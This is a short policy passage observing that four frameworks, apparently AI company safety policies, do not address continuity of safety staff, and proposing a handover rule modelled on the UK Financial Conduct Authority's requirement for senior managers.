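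None of the four appears to address continuity of staff directly, for example by requiring a handover, a minimum term for the head of safety or a notice to regulators when that person leaves. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority goes further by requiring many firms to take all reasonable steps to give new senior managers the information and material they need to do the job effectively. It suggests handover notes from the predecessor as one way to do this. A similar rule would cost AI companies little, though a reviewer the company had just dismissed might be unwilling to write the notes.
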